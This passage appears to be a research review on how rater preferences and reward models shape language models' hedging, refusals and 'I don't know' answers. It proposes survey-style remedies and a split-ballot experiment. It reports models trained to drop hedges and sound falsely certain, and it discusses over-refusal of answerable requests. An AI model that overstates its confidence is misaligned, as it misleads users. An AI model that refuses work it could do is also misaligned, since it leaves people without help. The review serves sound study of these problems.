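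A split-ballot experiment could estimate how many raters check the answers they compare. A random half of the raters would compare "I don't know" with the right names, and the other half would compare it with the wrong names. If raters who check always prefer a right name to "I don't know" and "I don't know" to a wrong name, the difference in how often "I don't know" wins equals the share who check. For example, if it won 44% of the time against wrong names and 14% against right ones, that share would be 30%. Raters who already knew the names would count as having checked, so the developer would also need questions whose answers few raters know.

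## Whether human feedback pushes models to abstain too little or too much

Raters who choose between replies without checking them can make models abstain less or more often, depending on which kind of reply they prefer. Most of the direct evidence on their preferences is about hedged answers, but a rater may dislike "I think it's Malia and Sasha" and still accept "I don't know", or the reverse.

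Raters can prefer answers to "I don't know" most of the time without being biased against abstention. If 80 of 100 answers are right, raters who check every one and prefer "I don't know" only to the wrong ones will choose it 20 times. Feedback pushes a model to abstain too little if raters also prefer wrong answers to "I don't know", or if the reward model learns the average 20% preference for "I don't know" and applies it to every question.

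### Hedges in the replies people chose

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets of compared replies, one of them synthetic, for hedges and for expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain". OpenAssistant had used these datasets to train an openly available reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected replies and 4.47% of the chosen ones. The difference was statistically significant but small, with hedged replies chosen about 47% of the time.

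Expressions of certainty were also more common in rejected replies (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), so replies containing them won about 48% of the time. On these figures alone, raters seem to have disliked expressions of certainty and uncertainty about equally. But in direct comparisons, raters chose hedged replies 8% less often than replies that expressed certainty, and 9% less often than replies that expressed neither. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty but do not particularly favor certainty.

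None of these comparisons holds the answer constant. When the researchers asked nine 2023 models multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. If the replies in the four collections followed the same pattern, raters who marked down errors but ignored hedges would still have chosen hedged replies less often.

Even a modest loss of hedges matters because people tend to rely on answers without them. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on it about 90% of the time when it opened with an expression of certainty, and nearly as often when it opened plainly. When it opened with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. A model that drops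 "I think" from a doubtful answer therefore removes the words that would have led most of these people to check it.

In a further experiment, other participants saw complete answers and chose whether to rely on each one or look it up. After each of 50 questions, they learned whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking it up, which is the scoring rule described earlier with λ = 1. For one group, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but sounded certain. That group made the right choice 76% of the time during the misleading stage and only 86% afterwards, when the wording matched the answers' accuracy again. Another group saw five right answers with needless hedges. It did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. Each group had 25 people, so the exact figures are rough, but they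 suggest that false certainty harms people's choices for longer than needless hedging does.

### How reward models score hedges

Zhou and colleagues also tested the OpenAssistant reward model itself, on questions about capital cities. It gave average scores of 4.03 to plain openings, 0.82 to expressions of certainty and −1.86 to hedges. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater prefers the plain one. Raters who choose hedged replies 47% of the time would produce a gap of about 0.12, roughly a fiftieth as large.

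Some of this difference may come from the test. The researchers scored only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", without naming a capital, whereas the reward model was trained on complete replies. The raters had also mostly compared longer texts, in which a single "perhaps" may hardly matter, while a hedge can make up most of a one-line answer.

A newer study used complete answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same reward model and four more recent ones, including the leader on a standard test of reward models. They took questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and wrote each answer either plainly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In their view, a reward model that is capable of the task should rank the replies in this order:

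right and plain ≥ right but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and plain

All five reward models broke this order by preferring a plain wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6%. Length does not fully explain the result. The hedge adds seven words, and some of the newer reward models give long replies lower scores, but the OpenAssistant model gives them higher scores and still preferred the plain answers.

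Even if hedged answers are wrong more often, that doesn't justify a reward model's preference for the confident version of a wrong answer over a hedged version of the same answer, because both are equally likely to be right. If the reward model judges the answer doubtful, the version that admits doubt is the better reply. A higher error rate among hedged answers might excuse some of the reward model's errors when the two answers differ, since a model that cannot check an answer would have reason to treat a hedge as a sign of error.

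Reward models also handle explicit statements of confidence poorly. In a 2025 study, Leng and colleagues added confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to replies and recorded how the scores changed. Fein and colleagues built on this using the labels "low", "medium" and "high", and checked whether each reward model preferred higher labels on questions where it had identified the right answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, the five reward models scored between 0.001 and 0.35. Training a model on such scores would do little to encourage it to state its confidence accurately.

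### Removing the penalty from a reward model

Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty on hedges without retraining. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, h, from which it calculates the score. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged replies and over plain ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents hedging. For each new reply, they removed the part of h that lies along p before the reward model calculated its score:

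h′ = h − (p · h)p

If h were just (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), the corrected list would be (0, 4). This would remove whatever the 3 had contributed to the reward model's score.

After this correction, the reward models still scored plain answers higher on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, but scored hedged answers higher on the others. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The correction is better than adding a bonus for hedging, which would favour hedged answers equally on every question.

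The same method worked less well for the confidence labels. At full strength, it raised the match between confidence and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing half as much left the second model at 0.35. The direction the researchers removed apparently contained some useful information about confidence as well as the bias. They did not train an answering model with the corrected scores, so the effect on what users would read is unknown. They also did not test replies that simply decline to answer, and a correction built from "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" might not change how reward models score "I don't know".

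### How a slight preference can become a strong one

Part of the gap between raters and reward models may come from how developers combine raters' choices. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when several people judge the same pair, the standard practice is to keep only the majority's choice. If each rater has a 60% chance of preferring the plain reply, a majority of five raters will prefer it 68% of the time. The Bradley–Terry gap then rises from 0.41 to 0.77, although no rater's opinion has changed. Majority voting cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that even reward models trained on every individual vote were about as decisive on pairs that divided raters as on pairs they agreed about.

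A reward model may also learn a simpler rule than the one raters followed. Suppose raters dislike hedges only on questions the model could easily have answered. To reproduce their choices, the reward model would have to estimate how hard each question was for the answering model. Penalising the words "I'm not sure" is much easier and matches most of the raters' choices, but it also penalises hedging when the doubt was justified, which is when hedging and abstention are most useful.

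Training the answering model can enlarge the preference again. With the usual penalty on drift from the starting model, this training has a known best solution. If a hedged reply scores Δ lower than a plain one and the penalty has weight β, the model that balances score against drift best will have

odds of hedging after training = odds before × exp(−Δ/β)

A small reward gap of 0.12 against hedged replies matches the raters' actual choices. With a penalty weight (β) of 0.05, that gap cuts the odds of hedging to about 9% of their earlier value, so a model that used to hedge half the time would hedge about 8% of the time. A reward model that copied the raters perfectly could therefore still produce a model that rarely hedges. Real training may stop well before hedging falls that far, and a higher β would preserve more of it. At a β of 0.2, the model would still hedge about 35% of the time.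 If hedged replies instead scored 0.12 higher, the model with a β of 0.05 would hedge in about 92% of its replies.

Older models changed in the direction you would expect from the raters' choices. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: one that had only learned to continue text, one fine-tuned on instructions and one trained with RLHF. The first two produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the RLHF version produced fewer. The Llama 2 models showed a similar reversal, but the researchers could compare only the starting model with one that had received both instruction fine-tuning and RLHF. These models date from 2020 to 2023, and developers may have changed other things between versions besides the use of feedback.

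### Votes against refusals and non-answers

Besides hedging, a reply can leave the user without an answer. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for features that predict which of two replies people prefer, using seven collections of human feedback. A program learned 32 ways the two replies in a pair tend to differ, and a language model described each difference in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, allowing for length. The table shows four results. HH-RLHF is a collection from Anthropic, and Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two models' replies and vote.

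| Collection | What the reply does | Change in win rate | Share of comparisons where replies differ in this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points | 20% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |

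A change of −14 points means, for instance, winning 43% of comparisons instead of 57%. The first three results may not show that people punish abstention, because each covers something else as well. The HH-RLHF feature combines uncertainty with deflection, so it may group a frank "I don't know" with a reply that avoids the subject. The PRISM feature concerns opinions, where there may be no fact for the model to know. On Chatbot Arena, the clearest examples of refusal were replies to sexual or otherwise toxic requests, and voters nearly always chose the reply that complied.

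Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, before their analysis. Their results therefore describe how people react to non-answers when they want advice, conversation or fiction. Even an honest apology leaves someone who asked for a story without one, whereas someone who asks for the names of Barack Obama's children loses nothing if the model would otherwise have given the wrong names.

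Some replies on Chatbot Arena claimed that the model could generate images, while others said it could not, which is closer to an admission of inability. Replies that claimed the ability, falsely or without support, won slightly less often, by 3 points. That difference is too small to show that voters reward candour, but it does not support the idea that they always punish it.

Raters for HH-RLHF preferred refusals of violent and illegal requests, whereas Arena voters preferred compliance. This contrast shows how much preferences depend on who is choosing and what they are asked to judge. A developer who combines the two collections trains the reward model on contradictory preferences, and relatively few labels can determine which one it learns. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on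 a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%). Its accuracy on other subjects did not clearly change. If labels on abstentions have similar effects, a small set of bad ones could do a lot of harm but would also be easy to correct.

### Why the same votes can look strongly or weakly opposed

Another analysis of Arena votes at first seems to show a much weaker dislike of refusals. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024. A language model marked which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers compared those marks with the votes. Their measure, strength, runs from −1 to 1. It was −0.05 both for refusing to answer and for acknowledging limitations or uncertainty, 0.10 for confident statements, and 0.11 for factual correctness as judged by the language model.

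Strength multiplies two quantities: how far the votes depart from an even split, and how often the trait separates the two replies at all. If a is the share of votes won by the reply with more of the trait, then

strength = (2a − 1) × share of pairs that differ in the trait

In the figures from Movva and colleagues, a drop of 31 points corresponds to winning about 34.5% of comparisons, and refusals separated the replies in 16% of them. The formula then gives −0.31 × 0.16, which rounds to −0.05, the value that Findeis and colleagues found. This value is small because few comparisons involved this difference, even though the dislike of refusals was strong.

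The share of pairs in which one reply admitted more uncertainty than the other is missing. If it was a quarter, the reply that admitted more uncertainty won 40% of the time, which would be a serious obstacle to teaching abstention. If it was every pair, that reply won 47.5% of the time, much like the hedged replies in the older data, and the obstacle would be mild. Even the exact share would not show how voters treat a full abstention, because the trait includes both "I may be wrong, but" and "I don't know".

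Findeis and colleagues found some evidence that preferences for length and formatting depend on the kind of rater. In MultiPref, a collection in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs of replies, these preferences were weakest among experts and strongest for GPT-4 Turbo. The strength of the preference for longer replies was about 0.31 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Experts may therefore be more willing to accept a short "I don't know", although they still clearly preferred longer replies.

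The researchers also compared the public release of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with an experimental version that appeared on Chatbot Arena. The Arena version was much more verbose (a strength of 0.97) and enthusiastic (0.95), but acknowledged its limitations only slightly less (−0.03). If Meta had adapted that version to please voters, it did so mainly through style. But the comparison does not show how Meta trained either version, and most Arena prompts may give a model little reason to admit ignorance.

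### When raters disagree about a refusal

Averages can also conceal disagreement between raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined MultiPref and another collection, HelpSteer2, both of which had several people judge every pair. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside cases where everyone's preference was slight. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and attributed most of them to differences in taste, such as how long a reply should be, rather than to mistakes.

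Refusals in which the model said it was unable to answer were a separate category, making up 4% of the sampled disagreements in each collection. In one case, a user wrote "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??" One reply said the expression could not be evaluated, and the other offered an interpretation. The answer is 20, so the refusal was unnecessary, but the raters did not agree that it was the worse reply. Some may have thought it reasonable to reject a garbled question. The sample contains too few such cases to show whether raters usually prefer the refusal or the attempt to answer.

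This kind of disagreement makes it hard to generalise about human feedback. If 60% of people would rather have a doubtful answer than "I don't know" and 40% would not, a reward model with one score per reply will favour the answer for everyone. The resulting model will abstain too little for the minority. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models that predict a range of scores were better at detecting pairs of replies that people disagree about.

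### AI judges can push the other way

Developers often replace human raters with language models that judge replies, and these models also tend to favor certain kinds of replies. On prompts about harmful topics where people had disagreed, Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge chose the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. When both replies refused, one that clearly stated a complete inability to comply lost 71% of the time to one that didn't. Refusals that suggested a solution won 74% of the time.

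Those results concern safety, but they suggest that on factual questions a judge might favour "I don't know, but the White House archives would list them" over "I don't know". This preference may improve answers if the suggestion is useful, but it may also teach a model to add unnecessary advice to every abstention.

The most recent evidence suggests that human feedback pushes models to hedge too much. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) took 96 answers a model had given to questions about images. They changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Three AI judges then scored both versions.

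| Judge | Average score, original | Average score, with added phrases | Fewer replies marked as containing invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 3 of 96 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 1 of 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 3 of 96 |

All three increases in score were statistically significant. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues regard them as a bias because the replies still made the same claims about the image. But Fein and colleagues propose ranking a hedged error above a plain one, and the judges had marked more than half of the original replies as containing invented content. The increase would clearly be a bias only if hedging also raised the scores of accurate descriptions, and the averages do not separate accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones. The added openings could also have raised the scores on their own.

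In a large collection of image descriptions labelled by AI judges, preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as rejected ones. The researchers trained a model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which learns from the choices without a separate reward model. Its replies then contained 2.3 times as many hedges as before, and "seems to be" became 4.1 times as common. Longer replies have room for more hedges, so a preference for length may partly explain both the 1.48 and 2.3 ratios.

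The task may explain the difference from the reward models in the earlier tests. A person who asks for a capital city wants one name, and a hedge makes the answer less useful. A judge who looks for invented details in a description has a reason to prefer cautious wording, which makes the description only slightly less useful. But a model can hedge more without abstaining more. A model that writes "there appears to be a dog" about a picture without a dog has made the same mistake as one that writes "there is a dog", and if it hedges everything, users can no longer use the hedges to judge which details to doubt.

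### Writing the preference for abstention into a rule

Developers can also decide in advance when to prefer an abstention to an attempted answer. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* for 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They gave four models each question with six different sets of passages. Three sets included the passage that supported the answer, mixed with nine others, and three contained only irrelevant passages. When the supporting passage was present, they ranked any attempt above an abstention, and then favored attempts that were faithful to the passages, correct and complete. When it was missing, they ranked an abstention above any attempt.

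Unlike a general preference for or against "I don't know", this rule can correct both kinds of error. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang and colleagues applied a similar principle by rewarding abstention on unsolvable problems and penalising it on solvable ones. The legal version, however, depends on the evidence supplied rather than on what the model knows. If a model remembered the right answer but had received only irrelevant passages, the rule would still favour "I don't know". That makes sense for a lawyer who needs an authority to cite, but it would teach a general chatbot to abstain too much.

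Training on the rule's choices initially had little effect. One model, Ministral 8B, agreed with the rule on 59.3% of test pairs before training and 61.9% afterwards. Franzone and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the length of replies. A common way to score a reply is to add up the logarithms of its words' probabilities, which are negative, so long replies tend to score lower. An abstention of 10 words averaging −1 each totals −10, so it scores higher than an answer of 100 words averaging −0.5, which totals −50, even though the abstention's words are less probable on average.

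When the researchers rewrote the refusals and rejected answers to match the length of the preferred answers, and added comparisons on general subjects, agreement rose to 84.9%. An apparent preference for abstaining can therefore be a preference for short replies. A reward model that favours length, as the OpenAssistant one does, would instead penalise short abstentions.

The comparisons on general subjects came from ContextualJudgeBench, which tests whether a judge prefers a refusal when the supplied documents do not contain the answer, so full abstentions have had some direct testing. Before further training, the models that Franzone and colleagues tried performed only slightly better than chance overall, and most did worse on refusals than on conciseness. The models seem to have been unable to tell when abstention is right, rather than strongly pushed in one direction. An AI judge produced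 the legal labels, no legal expert checked them, and the researchers did not examine whether the trained models write better answers themselves.

### Which direction the evidence supports

The case that human feedback pushes models to abstain too little is strongest for hedged answers to short factual questions. Human raters slightly disfavour these answers, all five reward models in the newer tests penalise them, and training can turn even a slight disadvantage into a large one. The case that feedback pushes models to abstain too much rests on AI judges of image descriptions and on rules designed to reward abstention. People did favour refusals in HH-RLHF, but those were refusals of violent or illegal requests and had nothing to do with whether the model knew an answer.

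The evidence on how people judge a plain "I don't know" in reply to a factual question is indirect. Arena voters and the workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment marked refusals down, but mostly where the model could have done what was asked. None of these studies reports how often people choose "I don't know" over a wrong answer whose error they could have found. Instructions could tell raters to follow OpenAI's ranking, which ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but raters can apply it only after they discover that an answer is wrong.

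Existing preference datasets could provide some of the missing data on how often raters prefer abstentions to answers. *AbstentionBench* (2025) sorted 300 replies into full abstentions, partial abstentions and answers. Researchers could sort the replies in a preference dataset the same way, check whether the competing answers are correct, and count separately how often abstentions beat right and wrong ones.

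Measuring the effect on the finished model requires a different comparison, between its answers to the same questions before and after training on preferences. Suppose a model first gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. After training, it gets 53 right and 42 wrong, and abstains on five. With 25 fewer abstentions, it gives three more right answers and 22 more wrong ones, so the feedback has pushed it towards abstaining too little. If it had instead given 22 more right answers and three more wrong ones, it would have been abstaining too much before, and the feedback would have improved it.

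## Which survey remedies carry over to collecting feedback

Survey researchers have spent decades developing ways to get people to report what they know and admit when they don't know. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue that AI developers should borrow these methods, because labelling training data is much like answering a web survey. In both, a person sees a prompt and picks from a fixed list of answers. The question can be factual, such as whether a photo contains a bicycle, or a matter of opinion, such as which reply is more helpful.

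They concede that labelling differs from surveys in some ways. Labelling tasks ask about things other than the labeller, in long runs of similar items, and often continue until the labeller chooses to stop, whereas a survey ends when the questions run out. A survey aims to estimate something about a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while labels are meant to teach a model a pattern to apply to new cases.

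Two other differences mean that a developer loses less than a survey researcher by accepting a "don't know." The developer can pass a question about Barack Obama's children to another rater, whereas only the respondent can report their own view of the estate tax. A rater can also look up the answer.

In the labelling experiments described below, people labelled tweets, encyclopedia sentences and similar material. They never judged a model's "I don't know", so the experiments did not test any of the remedies in this section on abstention.

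### Letting raters say they cannot judge

Many labelling tasks have no "skip" or "don't know" option. Jacob Beck and colleagues tested a "don't know" option in a 2022 experiment. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. The 1,007 participants, from the online platform Prolific, each labelled 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The questions came in three versions, each with and without the "don't know" option. According to Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, fewer than 3% chose the option and the overall distribution of labels did not change. They take this as preliminary evidence that offering the option does not encourage satisficing.

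That is far below the 15% in Elkjær and Wlezien's political survey, and the task probably explains much of the difference. A labeller can judge whether a tweet is offensive from what is on the screen, but a rater who has never heard of Obama's daughters can't judge an answer about them without looking it up. In the doctoral thesis *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) says the value of such an option "remains unclear".

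Bassignana and Plank (2022), in *CrossRE*, tried a milder version. A linguist marked relations between named things in sentences, such as a song belonging to a genre, and could tick "uncertain" while still giving a label. The linguist flagged 447 of about 18,600 relations, and 364 of those were in texts on natural science or AI, which often called for specialist knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model trained on the data scored much lower on flagged relations than on the rest in three subjects: 21 versus 41 in natural science, 27 versus 47 in AI, and 27 versus 76 in music. It did no worse, or hardly worse, in politics and literature, but those test sets contained only nine and eight flagged relations.

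Eckman, Plank and Kreuter attribute these flags to "labelers", but the flags all came from one trained person, whom the researchers employed for months and who had helped write the guidelines. The flags show that an expert's doubts can be informative, but not that hurried raters would report theirs.

The effect of a "cannot judge" option depends heavily on how often raters use it. In the earlier illustration, 30% of raters checked an answer that was probably wrong, and "I don't know" won only 38% of comparisons. If three raters in every 100, all from the group that didn't check, chose "cannot judge" and the developer dropped their votes, "I don't know" would still win only about 39%. For it to win half, 40 of the 70 who didn't check would have to choose "cannot judge".

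### Splitting the question across screens

Survey researchers would usually ask raters separately whether the answer is right and which reply is better, because people who face several options at once tend to pick the first reasonable one and skip the rest.

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this on labellers in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 people to one of five screen layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets, then trained BERT, a small language model, separately on the labels from each layout. The accuracy figures below average the model's accuracy on tweets that have the label in question and its accuracy on tweets that don't, so random guessing would score 50%.

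| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Accuracy on offensive language | Accuracy on hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
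| All tweets for offensive language, then all again | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite the first two rows as a clear case of a survey finding that improves training data. Kern and colleagues are more cautious, saying that no layout was clearly superior. On another standard measure of hate-speech detection, the single screen did slightly better. The test labels also came from the same pool of people, so a higher score means the model predicted labellers' answers better, not that those answers were more correct. The experiment does firmly establish that the layout changes the labels and that this change affects the model.

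For abstention, the developer could first ask raters whether the answer is right, wrong or impossible to judge, and then which reply they would rather receive. The developer could then distinguish raters who preferred the wrong names despite knowing they were wrong from those who had no idea. Asking about accuracy first might also prompt raters to check the answer, which would help here but make them less like ordinary users.

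### Follow-up questions and the work they create

Elkjær and Wlezien used a question about confidence to find out whose opinions were firm. A developer could similarly ask raters how likely an answer is to be right. Asking how sure they are of their choice would mix up preference and knowledge, since a rater can be certain of preferring an attempted answer without knowing whether it is true. The developer would have to check the raters' estimates against questions with known answers, because an AI's answer can inflate people's confidence, as Marcoccia and colleagues found.

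Follow-up questions can also change the answers that lead to them. Survey respondents sometimes learn that a "yes" brings more questions and start saying "no", which survey researchers call motivated misreporting. This may have happened in the 2022 tweet experiment. One version asked first whether a tweet was hate speech, and only a "no" led to a question about offensive language. Labellers marked 82% of the tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Another version asked first about offensive language, and only a "yes" led to the question about hate speech. There, labellers marked 73% of the tweets as one or the other. Some may have been avoiding the extra question, though the change of order could also have altered how they understood the task.

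Beck reports a similar result from a later study, in which people checked labels they believed an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a label when flagging an error meant supplying the right value. A developer who asks for more work only after "this answer is wrong" or "cannot judge" should therefore expect fewer of both responses. The remedy is to ask the same follow-up question after every choice.

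### Pressing once before accepting "cannot judge"

Kuha and colleagues got more answers by pressing respondents, but the answers were weak, especially on attitudes. *Emulating Interviewers in an Online Survey* (De Leeuw, Hox and Scherpenzeel, 2011) reports an earlier, more encouraging Dutch experiment, in which members of a national panel received six yes-or-no questions about the use of embryos in medical research. When someone online answered "don't know", a pop-up message thanked them and asked whether they leaned towards yes, leaned towards no or really did not know.

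Among people who had a "don't know" option on the screen, the message cut the average number of such answers from 1.32 out of six to 0.51. The number of people who answered all six questions rose from 475 to 892. Reliability, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistent the six answers are with one another, fell only from 0.69 to 0.66, and de Leeuw and colleagues conclude that the message did not cause more guessing. But this measure can't rule out every kind of guessing, because a person who answered "yes" to everything after the message would make the answers look more reliable.

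Raters need a different message, because asking which reply they lean towards would invite the unchecked preferences that the developer wants to avoid. It would be better to ask them to spend two minutes searching, and to accept "cannot judge" if they still can't tell. If only raters who chose "cannot judge" received this request, they would soon learn to choose a reply instead. So the developer could send it after one comparison in ten, whatever the rater had chosen.

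### Speed, test questions and explanations

Web surveys can record how long each screen takes and warn people who go too fast. The warnings slow respondents down, and *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2017) found no noticeable increase in people abandoning the survey. The researchers also had some respondents promise to answer carefully, which helped on several measures. Beck says speeding among labellers has hardly been studied.

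Even in surveys, a fast answer isn't necessarily a careless one. Zhang and Conrad describe a 1991 study in which people who kept their view after hearing a counterargument had answered faster than those who changed it. Similarly, a rater who already knows the names of Obama's children can choose correctly within seconds. Timing data can show that a rater didn't have time to read two long replies, but they are of little use when the replies are short. Recording whether the rater opened a search page would be more informative, though it would take away some of the rater's privacy.

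Warnings also leave the rater's pay unchanged. At the speeds that Jain and De Langis and their colleagues recorded, a rater paid a fixed fee per comparison would earn roughly 60% less per hour if they checked one sentence in every pair. If the developer wants raters to check, paying for that time is probably more important than any on-screen message.

Many labelling projects already mix in items with known labels to catch people who misunderstand the task. Surveys also use simpler checks, such as an instruction to choose "yellow", but these would not be enough for abstention. Hosking and colleagues' workers passed an attention check and still misjudged facts, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent ratings persisted among people who had passed theirs. The items with known labels need believable errors, such as "Jenna and Barbara", and raters should judge whether the answer is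 right. If raters judged which reply is better, the developer would be marking their values as correct or incorrect.

Test items could also make raters too cautious, as earlier quality controls apparently did with Brown and Pope's Mechanical Turk workers. Raters who lose work for each mistake might choose "cannot judge" even when they are fairly sure, so a developer would do better to reward correct verdicts than to punish every mistake.

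Asking raters to explain their choices holds them accountable, as voting aloud does. Research that Beck reviews found that written reasons can improve labels, but that experienced workers were less likely to give optional ones. Beck suggests collecting reasons in a small trial before the main task to expose misunderstandings. For abstention, a reason such as "more accurate" would be weak evidence, since Wu's participants readily justified choices they had not made. The developer can verify a link or a sentence copied from a source. Raters should have to supply one for answers they mark right as well as those they mark wrong, or they will find it easiest to mark everything right.

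### Using ties and "cannot judge" in a reward model

The Bradley–Terry formula has no place for a rater who chooses neither reply, so a developer who uses it in its basic form has to discard such votes or split them. The statistician Roger Davidson published an extension in 1970 that allows ties. If d is the score of reply A minus the score of reply B, then

P(A preferred) = exp(d/2) / D

P(B preferred) = exp(−d/2) / D

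P(tie) = ν / D

where D = exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν

The number ν sets how common ties are overall. When ν is 0, ties never happen and the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry. When ν is 1, equally good replies tie a third of the time. The developer fits the reward model as before, except that the penalty for a tie is the negative logarithm of P(tie). This penalty is smallest when the two scores are equal, so each tie moves the scores closer together.

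Suppose that 100 raters compare an answer with "I don't know" on each of two questions, and that ν, estimated from the rest of the data, is 1.

| Question | Chose the answer | Chose "I don't know" | Tie | Score gap, ties discarded | Score gap, ties used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 | 16 | 20 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Second | 16 | 4 | 80 | 1.39 | 0.36 |

On both questions, raters who had a preference chose the answer over "I don't know" four to one, so the questions look identical if the ties are discarded. Counting the ties shows that most raters had no preference on the second question. The answer's lead is therefore smaller there, which matters because later training can turn even a slight advantage into a strong habit.

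Unlike a rater who calls a wrong answer and "I don't know" equally good, a rater who chooses "cannot judge" can't tell whether the answer is wrong and so hasn't expressed a view about its value. Counting the 80 as ties would weaken the reward for right answers on such questions as much as the reward for wrong ones.

The developer could instead give the reward model a second output, c, which predicts how likely a rater is to say "cannot judge":

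P(cannot judge) = c

P(A preferred) = (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−d))

A "cannot judge" vote then raises c without directly moving the scores. When c is high, the developer knows that the scores depend on a minority of raters, and can send the question to an expert or use an answer key. However, the scores still come only from raters who felt able to choose, and some of them may have felt able only because the wrong answer sounded confident.

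### A split-ballot study of abstention feedback

A single experiment could test the "cannot judge" option and also separate raters' ignorance from their preferences. About 1,000 raters would be randomly split into four groups of 250. Each rater would compare a model's answer with a plain "I don't know" on 20 factual questions that few people can answer from memory. Ten of the model's answers would be right and ten wrong, in random order. Two of the groups would see a reliable verdict on whether each answer was correct. One of these groups, and one of the other two, would also have a "cannot judge" option. All raters could search the web, and the software would record, with their consent, whether they did. Raters who had not seen the verdicts would also estimate how likely each answer was to be right, but only at the end, because asking earlier might prompt them to check.

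The main result would be the gap between how often raters choose "I don't know" over wrong answers and how often they choose it over right ones, as a share of all comparisons. As before, this gap estimates the share of raters who check. Suppose the figures start at 44% and 14%, and half of the raters who don't check then move to "cannot judge". The figures fall to 37% and 7%, but the gap stays at 30 points because the option has removed only uninformed votes. If a third of those who would have checked use the option instead of checking, the gap falls to 20 points. With groups of this size, and moderately similar choices by the same rater, chance would produce a difference of about six points between two groups.

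The rival views lead to different expectations for the groups that see no verdict.

| View of "don't know" | Who uses "cannot judge" | Effect of the option on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| An honest report | Raters who could not tell after a fair attempt | Little or none |
| Avoided effort | Raters who have not searched, more of them late in the session | Shrinks, because some who would have checked no longer do |
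| A hidden answer | Hesitant raters, whose later estimates still separate right answers from wrong | Shrinks, because useful judgements disappear |

People who want scoring rules to replace raters would expect the gap to be small among raters who don't see the verdict, with or without the option, and far larger among raters who see it. If the gap were nearly as large without the verdict, the main argument for leaving raters out would be much weaker for questions like these.

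The groups that see the verdict also test whether raters prefer an answer they know to be wrong, a problem that no change to the screen can fix. If many do, then ignorance is not what pushes the model to abstain too little, and better checking would not help. If nearly all choose "I don't know", that would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the word "wrong" hints at the choice the researcher expects.

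A plain verdict also can't show how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. To measure that, another group of raters could see a probability that varies between questions, such as "this answer has a 60% chance of being right". If half of them chose "I don't know" at 40%, their threshold would be 40%, which corresponds to a penalty λ of about 0.67.

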